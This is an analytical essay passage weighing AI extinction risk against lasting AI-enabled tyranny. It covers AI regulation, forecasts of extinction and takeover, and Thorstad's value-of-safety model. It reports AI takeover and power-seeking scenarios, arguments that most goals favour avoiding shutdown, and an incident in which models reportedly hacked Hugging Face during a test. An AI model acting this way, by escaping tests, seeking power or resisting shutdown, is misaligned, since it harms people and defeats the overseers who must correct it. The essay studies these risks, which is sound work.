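Those dates make the accord easier to check, but the accord does little to stop companies from racing each other. A company could risk being more careful if it knew that its rivals were being careful too, but the audit reports go to each company's own board, not to its rivals. A company that falls behind can also abandon its promises without breaking any law.

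Several states have gone further. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Other states have retreated, including Colorado, which replaced its AI Act with a version that the privacy group EPIC says drops many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

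Utah's bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote. The result does not prove that voters cared about AI, but opposing the White House on it evidently did not stop him from winning.

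The AI industry has not persuaded Congress to pass the single set of national rules it wants. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting, but an outline that one of its sponsors released in November would let stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December 2026.

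The November elections gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, and more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll is ambiguous, since voters worried that data centres will raise their electricity bills may not be thinking about extinction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

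American government has therefore been slow and divided, but the industry does not simply control it. Regulatory capture can also create rules as well as block them. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, which would concentrate power in the firms that already lead.

These failures also differ from those of a kleptocracy, because Congress does not keep Americans poor or unfree by failing to pass an AI law. Reforms that let a legislature act on expert advice might substantially reduce the risk of extinction, but honest policing in a poor country with no large AI industry would hardly affect it. Work on "political dysfunction" in general therefore does not necessarily reduce the risk from AI.

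### The fear of world government

If only global rules can prevent extinction, somebody has to enforce them everywhere. Bryan Caplan, whose account of totalitarian succession depends on rival states, warned on Econlib in 2008 that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government that turned totalitarian. He thinks the lesson from the history of totalitarianism is that people underrate moderation and inaction. Many countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century gradually grew rich, while many that waged "total war" on it stopped growing and starved.

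The lesson applies poorly to extinction, because nobody can learn from having waited too long to prevent it, whereas a country that is too patient with poverty can change its policy later. But Caplan's warning about institutions does not depend on that comparison. Even a small chance of a world government turning totalitarian would matter, because it would have no rivals.

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, has put the warning in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, and in lectures later that year, he suggested that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety under one world state. His point, apart from the theology, is that a frightened public may accept any power that claims to protect it. That can be true whether or not the danger is real, so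 it doesn't show that AI is safe. Douthat pressed him on whether the surveillance and military technology he invests in might be just what such a ruler would need.

Some extinction risks require little government. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that people who track asteroids were asking for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and cameras. Whether AI can be handled with almost as little government depends on how many machines somebody has to monitor.

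Krueger thinks a rule keeping humans in charge of decisions would require unprecedented surveillance, because people can run AI on their own computers. He calls this approach "lock it down" and considers it dangerous and likely to fail. He would instead remove the largest data centres, the recent advanced chips and the means of making them. These are concentrated in a few places, and he would leave consumer electronics alone. Mattila still worries that this would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and thinks those who want such powers must first show how the catastrophe would happen.

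The policy proposal Keep the Future Human takes a less drastic approach. Whoever controls AI hardware would report the total computation performed on it. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate a new agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee the training and running of AI. Governments would impose the rules on their own companies, so the agency would need inspectors and records but no army.

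The IAEA has existed since 1957 without governing anybody, but it could not stop North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. An agency too weak to oppress people may also be too weak to restrain a determined state, and member governments would then have to apply the pressure themselves. They could share control of AI by requiring several governments to approve very large training runs. This would make it harder for one of them to use AI secretly, although governments that trusted each other more than their own citizens might agree to exempt their own projects.

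Inspecting hardware will also become harder over time if AI needs less of it. Several American bills apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods halved the computation needed every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take only about 10²³ after ten years, and far more machines could perform them. The reply to Caplan and Thiel is therefore convincing while dangerous AI needs rare and conspicuous equipment, but much less so afterwards.

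### An AI that obeys a tyrant

A post on the forum LessWrong, *O(“AGI Safety”)>O(“Stop Tyrants”)*, offers a more hopeful connection between the two problems. Its title loosely uses computer scientists' notation for difficulty to say that AI safety is the harder problem. It argues that people need to be able to switch off an AI that goes berserk, just as they need to be able to depose a ruler without him using the army to stop them. A reliable method for switching off such an AI should therefore also work for deposing a ruler.

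One commenter imagined that a simple training method worked perfectly and made AI do exactly what its user wanted. Dictators would remain in power, since the method does nothing to remove them. The post overlooks who controls the AI. An AI that stops whenever its owner tells it to is safe in the engineer's sense, but it would also make ideal secret police for a tyrant. Another commenter expected a friendly superhuman AI to send robots to arrest the world's dictators. That would require an AI with good aims of its own or good people in charge of it, and obedience doesn't provide either.

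Reducing the risk of extinction from AI can make tyranny more likely, because a dictator may take power in some of the futures where humanity survives. Let *a* be the probability that AI escapes control and kills everyone, and *b* the probability that, if it stays under control, someone uses it to impose a lasting tyranny. The chance of tyranny is then (1 − *a*)*b*. If *a* is 20% and *b* is 25%, each disaster has a 20% chance. Suppose that safety research halves *a* to 10% without changing *b*. Extinction becomes ten percentage points less likely, but tyranny becomes 2.5 points more likely.

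The research is still worth doing in this example. With *L* again standing for the loss, each percentage point off *a* is worth one-hundredth of

*L*(extinction) − *b* × *L*(tyranny).

This is negative only if *b* × *L*(tyranny) exceeds *L*(extinction). With *b* at 25%, the tyranny would have to be more than four times as bad as extinction. Someone could believe that if they thought life under the tyranny would be far worse than death and escape nearly impossible. For most others, the figures are a reason to work on lowering *b* as well as on AI safety. Success with AI safety makes lowering *b* more valuable, because it leaves more futures in which a tyrant could take over.

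The calculation treats *a* as independent of what would-be tyrants do, but *a* may depend on it. In the online discussion of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust AI with the force he needs and cannot easily use people to check it. If this is right, preventing coups also lowers *a*.

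### Work that serves both aims

| Work | Risk of extinction | Risk of lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing AI systems for hidden aims and loyalties | Lower | Lower |
| Protecting models from theft | Lower | Lower |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Lower | Lower |
| Making AI obey its owner in everything | Lower | Higher |
| Merging rival projects into one | Probably lower | Higher |
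| Joint inspection of large data centres | Lower | Little change |
| Surveillance of all computer use | Perhaps lower | Higher |
| Fighting corruption where there is little advanced AI | Little change | Lower, mainly in that country |

Audits help with both dangers because an auditor can look for a hidden aim without knowing whether it arose by accident in training or a plotter put it there. Security against theft helps because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and the thief may be working for a dictator. Whistleblowers can report a reckless experiment or an illegal order. These measures can still fail if the government that receives the reports is planning a coup, so some of the auditors and courts must be independent of it.

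Merging AI projects involves the hardest trade-off. It ends the race and lets a single project take as long as safety requires, but it also gives one group the exclusive access to powerful AI that Davidson and his colleagues fear. Carvalho favours competition policy, which disperses power, but in the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, additional teams can raise the risk of disaster. A joint project in which several governments and outside bodies can each see the work and halt it would avoid the worst dangers of both racing and exclusive control, if they could agree to set one up.

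Obedience involves a similar trade-off, which the design of the AI may ease. An AI that refuses to fire on protesters is useful against a tyrant, but one that resists its owners whenever it thinks they are wrong is harder to correct if its own judgment is faulty. Developers could train an AI to refuse orders such as firing on protesters, but never to resist being switched off or retrained. A tyrant could still have it retrained, but he would need engineers, who could also refuse.

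## Forecasts of extinction from AI and of lasting tyranny

The figures above for AI escaping control (20%) and for a tyrant exploiting it (25%) are only illustrations. Forecasters have made many real estimates for AI but very few for tyranny. Those for AI range from almost zero to almost certain, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Some estimate the chance of extinction, and others the chance of a takeover or of disempowerment, either of which people could survive. In a takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their makers' wishes. Disempowerment is the loss of people's control over their own future, which could also happen gradually.

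### Estimates for AI

The best-known estimate comes from Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives a chance of about 1 in 10 that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that this combines a 50% chance that someone builds AI more capable than humanity this century with a 20% chance that people then lose control of their future. The estimate therefore covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Ord warns that it could easily be three times too high or too low.

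The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction itself in a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The participants gave probabilities, argued in teams over several months and then revised their answers. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of the world's people, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

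Those arguments hardly narrowed the gap. In 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. After eight weeks the worried group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had gone from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1%. The two groups were much closer on the chance that AI would lead to some very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics put it at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon such an outcome would happen.

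The largest surveys are of AI researchers, who know the technology but have no special record as forecasters. Katja Grace has led four of them for the research group AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question, on the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The mean is so far above the median because about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

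These answers are hard to interpret. The main question sets no deadline and combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who thought extinction impossible could still answer 20%. The answers also depend on wording. In 2023, other respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median for AI causing it in any way was only 5%, although that broader event must be at least as likely.

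The results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to the latest round, and about 10% replied. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, while researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much selection can affect the results. People who came to a Harvard talk on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the talk began.

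The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regretted taking part in the survey. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Grace answered that it is important to know what AI researchers think. Both points are fair. The survey is good evidence that worry about AI is common in the field, but poor evidence of how likely extinction is.

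In September 2026, several prominent people estimated the chance of extinction alone, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in protest at the danger. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called extinction the most likely outcome. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

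Many other published estimates are for outcomes other than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. It lists the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, which was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that killed most people at 11%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which is also not the same as extinction.

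*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio's 20% and the 10–25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both refer to catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years unless more safeguards are introduced. Their threshold for catastrophe was even lower, at over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that.

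The newest survey, described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Someone could hold this policy view while thinking the chance of extinction was only 1%.

### Whether a takeover would leave survivors

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of killing everyone, and he expects about half of the people then alive to die on average. He accepts that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would kill them all, probably as a by-product of industry that boiled the oceans or dismantled the Earth. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues the same about an AI that is truly indifferent to people. The dispute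 is about whether an AI that took over would be that indifferent.

Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough to save them. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have some such motive and a 20% chance that a faint motive would fail anyway, for instance because rival AIs were racing each other to expand. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI that does not want to expand quickly, he puts extinction from industrial growth at 15%. The rest of his 25% estimate comes from AI that wants people dead or kills them to secure its power.

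The 85% estimate matters most here, and one reader would put it no higher than 10–15%. The reader argues that training would have to go very well for an AI to care about real people rather than some distortion, such as simulated people who constantly praise it, and would not expect a takeover if training went that well. On the reader's figures, nearly nine takeovers in ten would end in extinction. Some of the other possible motives Greenblatt gives for an AI to spare humans are exotic, such as trade with aliens who would pay for it. Nobody has observed an AI of this kind, so both estimates depend on guesses about what it would want.

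If every catastrophe in Ord's 10% began with a takeover, the chance of extinction would be 2.5% on Greenblatt's estimate and almost 9% on the reader's. The difference matters a great deal to anyone counting deaths, but less to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future. This is because if an AI kept people alive in something like a wildlife refuge, they would probably never regain control, so the survivor argument would hardly apply to them.

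### The case for a high estimate

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual argument around by asking how humanity could survive. They find four main ways:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- People ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AI has no wish to destroy humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that does.

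Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are their chances of success, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

If each of the four ways humanity could survive has a 50% chance of working, the risk that all four fail is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets a risk of 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the optimist overconfident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%.

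They raise a difficulty for each way of surviving. The science may not stall, and millions of AIs only as capable as people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces. A ban would have to hold everywhere for a very long time, even though every country and company would gain by breaking it. AI workers will serve companies in conflict with one another and will compete with people for energy and materials. If an AI simply ignored humanity and flew off into space, developers would build a more useful one. Detection and shutdown would have to work almost perfectly, because small risks add up. A 0.01% chance of disaster each year comes to about 26% over three thousand years.

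One reason to be careful with the 5% is that it covers a few thousand years. Another is that "destruction" here includes a drastic fall in population and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. Giving each way of surviving an even chance is also less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how many ways one counts. Two would give 25%, and six would give 1.6%.

The argument is more useful for showing sceptics what they have to believe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI is ever built. To estimate the risk at under 5%, a sceptic must then be at least 75% confident that such an AI would have harmless aims or that people could stop it.

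### The case for a low estimate

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the idea that powerful AI would want to disempower people. He criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about the period up to 2070. In 2021, Carlsmith gave each step of this argument a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
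| Building powerful AI that pursues goals becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building it with the right aims is much harder than building an attractive version with the wrong ones | 40% |
| Some systems with the wrong aims seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

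Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The third and fourth steps rely on the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad accepts this claim, but denies that an AI would therefore seek power whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if AI systems care so little about people that they would accept disempowering all of humanity. Faulty training does produce odd goals. For example, one simple program that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead. But Thorstad thinks mistakes like this become rarer as systems learn from more varied material. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in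 order to find a cure for cancer faster, and its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

He also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that seems to show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem works by swapping an AI's rewards between outcomes and counting how many of the resulting goals favour each action. In a simple version, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are assigned at random to shutdown and two other outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in three, so most goals favour staying on. Thorstad objects that training does not assign goals at random. Similarly, there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this does not make a well-raised person likely to harm her.

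In another objection, he replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep for ever. By the same counting argument, most goals would then favour those states. Either that conclusion is right and the danger is easy to remove, or it is absurd and the counting argument was never strong evidence of what an AI would do.

A model can, however, explain why something is wrong and still do it. In late July 2026, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* recounts, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Hundreds of AI agents had worked together to reach the open internet. The models could presumably have explained why hacking a stranger's computers is wrong. The incident undermines Thorstad's confidence in moral understanding, but hacking a company is a long way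 from disempowering humanity, and his argument centres on that gap. Cappelen and his co-authors offer another objection, that competition for resources could bring AI into conflict with people even if its makers had given it no hostile aim.

Thorstad gives no probability of his own, and a flawed argument for a danger does not show that the danger is small. But a reader who accepted his critique and cut the probability of Carlsmith's fourth step from 65% to 5% would reduce the total from 5% to about 0.4%.

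Other sceptics doubt that an AI could kill everyone, even if that were its goal. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, and so would have every reason to keep them alive. Full automation would take a long time, and each major step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. But an AI might need human help only once, to make a deadly virus. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that people already ask AI which experiments to run, so he can easily imagine a much smarter system tricking somebody into building and releasing one. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such a virus would probably not work. He compares making one to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced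 piece can ruin the whole thing.

AI's dependence on human labour is a strong reason to doubt that it will kill everyone within ten years. This reason is much weaker over a century, because companies are trying to automate that labour and an AI could wait until they succeed. The dependence also protects people only if they use their chances to intervene, and they might not if stopping could mean losing to a rival.

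### Estimates for tyranny

Caplan has made the only well-known estimate for anything close to the thousand-year tyranny. In his Econlib summary of his chapter, he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He admits that this involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

His estimate in the chapter also depends heavily on whether rival states survive. If the number of independent countries does not fall over the thousand years, he lowers the probability to 0.1%. If it falls to one, he raises it to 25%. If these were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world state. Someone who thought AI would let one country dominate the rest could accept his reasoning and still reach a much higher figure.

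His event differs from the thousand-year tyranny in two ways. It excludes a long succession of ordinary dictatorships, which would count as a thousand-year tyranny, so the tyranny could be more likely than 5%. It also includes regimes that never end, which are worse. Ord gives no separate figure for a lasting dystopia under human rulers. In his table, it would have to fall under "other" human-made risks. He puts these at 1 in 50 over the next century, but they include much besides tyranny. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, and nearly three-quarters of respondents said "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. The question measured concern, not probability, and did not specify that the rule would last a thousand years.

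Figures on present-day autocracy cannot replace a forecast of lasting tyranny. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, and estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. The share was last that high in 1978, but it fell to about half over the next 25 years, so the earlier high did not last a generation. Most of these governments are not totalitarian, and none rules the world. Still, many people already live under governments that might use AI to entrench themselves.

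### The figures on one footing

The estimates cover periods from ten years to several thousand. The simplest way to compare them is to assume that the risk is the same in every century. If a danger has a probability *P* over *n* centuries, its probability per century is then

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*).

For Caplan's 5% over ten centuries this gives about 0.5%.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | Per century |
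|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 100 years | 10% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.5% |
| Hubinger | Extinction from AI | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 65% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | About 3,000 years | At least 5% | At least 0.2% |
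| Caplan | World totalitarian government lasting 1,000 years or more | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% | 0.5% |

Ord's figure is twenty times Caplan's, but it covers more than extinction. Adjusting it by Greenblatt's estimate of the share of AI takeovers that would kill everyone lowers the ratio to about five. The superforecasters' figure for extinction is about the same as Caplan's for tyranny.

The assumption of a constant risk is doubtful, as Hubinger's row shows. He expects the danger to come soon, when AI first becomes more capable than people, but he need not think every later decade will be as dangerous. If AI is what makes a thousand-year regime possible, most of the risk of tyranny could likewise fall in the decades when rulers first acquire it. If four of Caplan's five percentage points fall in this century, Ord's figure is only two and a half times as large. Even if all five do,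 Ord's figure is still twice as large, so anyone who thinks tyranny is the more likely danger this century must reject at least one of the two estimates.

Caplan made his estimate in 2008, when AI was far less capable, which is some reason to raise his total as well as to move it forward. There is no agreement on how much to raise it, and it is easier to describe how AI could help a dictator than to express the effect as a percentage.

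### How good the forecasts are

Nobody can check these forecasts in time to learn from them. The limited evidence on long-range prediction in general is discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over nearly two decades and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead.

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The experts gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated the technology, the superforecasters by more. Across all the short-term questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their record does not show whose extinction forecast deserves more trust.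 Faster progress also does not necessarily make extinction more likely, since it brings the danger closer but may also prompt people to act.

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people have changed quickly. According to Portfolio, researchers gave this an even chance of happening by 2059 in the 2022 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the 2024 survey. When asked when every occupation could be automated, the 2024 respondents answered 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, but the answers were 56 years apart, and estimates of extinction depend on judgments at least as difficult.

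Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects several for AI but acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a sense unprecedented. The choice of class can change the forecast greatly. The record of past technologies suggests a tiny risk, since none of the thousands invented so far has killed everyone. But every human species except ours has died out, and competition with a more capable relative may have contributed, so that comparison suggests a large risk. Forecasts of world tyranny have the same problem, because there has never been a world government of any kind.

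The estimates still make it hard to defend the view that extinction from AI is impossible or certain, since people who have studied it carefully reject both. They don't support a precise ranking of the two risks, because the superforecasters' estimate is as far from Ord's as Caplan's is. The figure for tyranny is weaker because it is one economist's guess from 2008, and nobody in the tournament or the surveys of AI researchers was asked for a probability of the same event.

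## Estimates of what additional work achieves

A forecast gives the size of a danger, but a donor can only pay for a change in it. Two dangers of the same size can differ enormously in how much the next dollar or year of work would reduce them. People who study cause prioritisation usually break the effect of extra money into scale, tractability and neglectedness, in a form that the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed:

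**good per dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ dollar).**

The first factor is scale, the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. The second is tractability, how much of the problem extra effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which is high when few people work on a problem, because an extra dollar then increases total spending by a larger percentage.

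Suppose that one problem reduces the world's well-being by 1,000 units and receives $10 billion a year in funding, while another reduces it by 100 units and receives $10 million. Increasing the funding for either problem by 1% would solve 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million would increase the larger budget by 0.01% and gain 0.01 units of well-being. It would increase the smaller budget by 10% and gain 1 unit, which is 100 times as much.

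Tractability probably varies less than the other two factors. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill with the economist Philip Trammell, gives a reason. If each doubling of resources solves 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved completely by a single doubling, and large, neglected problems that easy to solve must be rare. MacAskill and Trammell therefore expect most problems that seem at all tractable to be within a factor of about a hundred of one another in tractability. The exceptions are problems that nobody could solve even in theory, or that nobody has a plan for attacking.

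Neglectedness can also differ within a single problem. Many people work against autocracy, but very few work on preventing military coups that rely on AI.

### Thorstad's model

A long future seems to make any reduction in extinction risk enormously valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that this is false if the risk stays high. He accepts expected value, and his argument is compatible with the total view, so he is not relying on an unusual moral theory. He starts from a simple model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which each century that people survive has the same value *v* and each carries the same risk *h* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *h*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

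*v*[(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + (1 − *h*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *h*)/*h*.

With a risk of 20% a century, this comes to 4*v*, or four centuries' worth. With a risk of 0.1%, it comes to 999*v*.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fh*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *h*)/*h* for everything after it, which add up to *v*/*h*. The programme therefore gains

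*fh* × *v*/*h* = *fv*.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk lowers the chance of extinction this century by ten times as much as halving a 2% risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long, so either is worth half a century. Even removing this century's risk altogether would gain only one century.

Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case. A cut of a tenth of a point gains 0.5*v* if the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005*v* if it is 20%. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth, which some advocates would value very highly because so many future people are at stake. In the simple model, it is worth a trillionth of a century, or about ten months of one person's life with eight billion people alive. Lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

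If recovery is certain and the risk of extinction stays at 1% per century, extinction is only about ten times worse than the thousand-year tyranny. If the risk is 20%, the two are almost equally bad, because people can expect only four more centuries, and a tyranny that makes life neutral would waste about 3.6 of them.

Thorstad tries to restore the high value of safety work by changing the assumptions. If each century's value grows in direct proportion to its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, still gains only 0.5*v*, where *v* is the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of the number, the gain is 4.5*v*. With a risk of 0.2%, the same proportional cut would gain 49,950*v*, so growth raises the value of safety work far more for those who think the risk is low. He then supposes that one programme could lower the risk in every future century.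 At a starting risk of 20%, a 10% cut then gains five-ninths of *v*, and a 90% cut gains 45*v*.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similar result through economics. People discount future benefits partly because they may die first. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by leaving children who will enjoy those benefits, but extinction kills the children too. In a family line of constant size, the discount rate therefore equals the risk of extinction. People who come to believe that the risk is high become more impatient and have less reason to invest in anything with distant returns, including preventing extinction. This is a theoretical explanation of why people spend so little on reducing the danger, but it does not justify their choice, because somebody could still care about future people more than the model allows.

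### If the danger passes

Most people who worry about extinction do not expect the risk to stay at 20%. They think humanity is in what Carl Sagan called the time of perils, a dangerous period between inventing powerful technology and learning to control it. To model this, Thorstad keeps the risk at *h* for *N* centuries and then lets it fall to a much lower level. If *V*(safe) is the value of the future from that point on, cutting this century's risk by *f* gains

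*fv*[1 − (1 − *h*)^*N*] + *fh*(1 − *h*)^(*N*−1) × *V*(safe).

The first term never exceeds *v*. The second can be very large, because averting extinction now may let people reach the safe period. The table shows the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by 10%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
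| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

A high current risk can also strengthen the case for action if the danger lasts one century. The gain is then *fhv* divided by the later risk, so doubling *h* doubles the value of the work. Many people think about AI this way, expecting one critical transition and, if people get through it, a long and fairly safe future.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so soon or so far. Some hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he replies that they describe the virtues they hope for and hardly explain how these would reduce the risk. If nations united and leaders cared about everyone, not only their own citizens, the government of a country with 5% of the world's people, slightly more than the United States has, would care about twenty times as many people. For India or China, the increase would be about sixfold. That is a big improvement, but much smaller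 than the fall in risk that the argument needs. He also doubts that voters would tolerate a government far more patient than they are.

The best argument for a fall in risk, in his view, comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. But Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a method of deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources well, but no country has much incentive to pay for a benefit that every other country shares.

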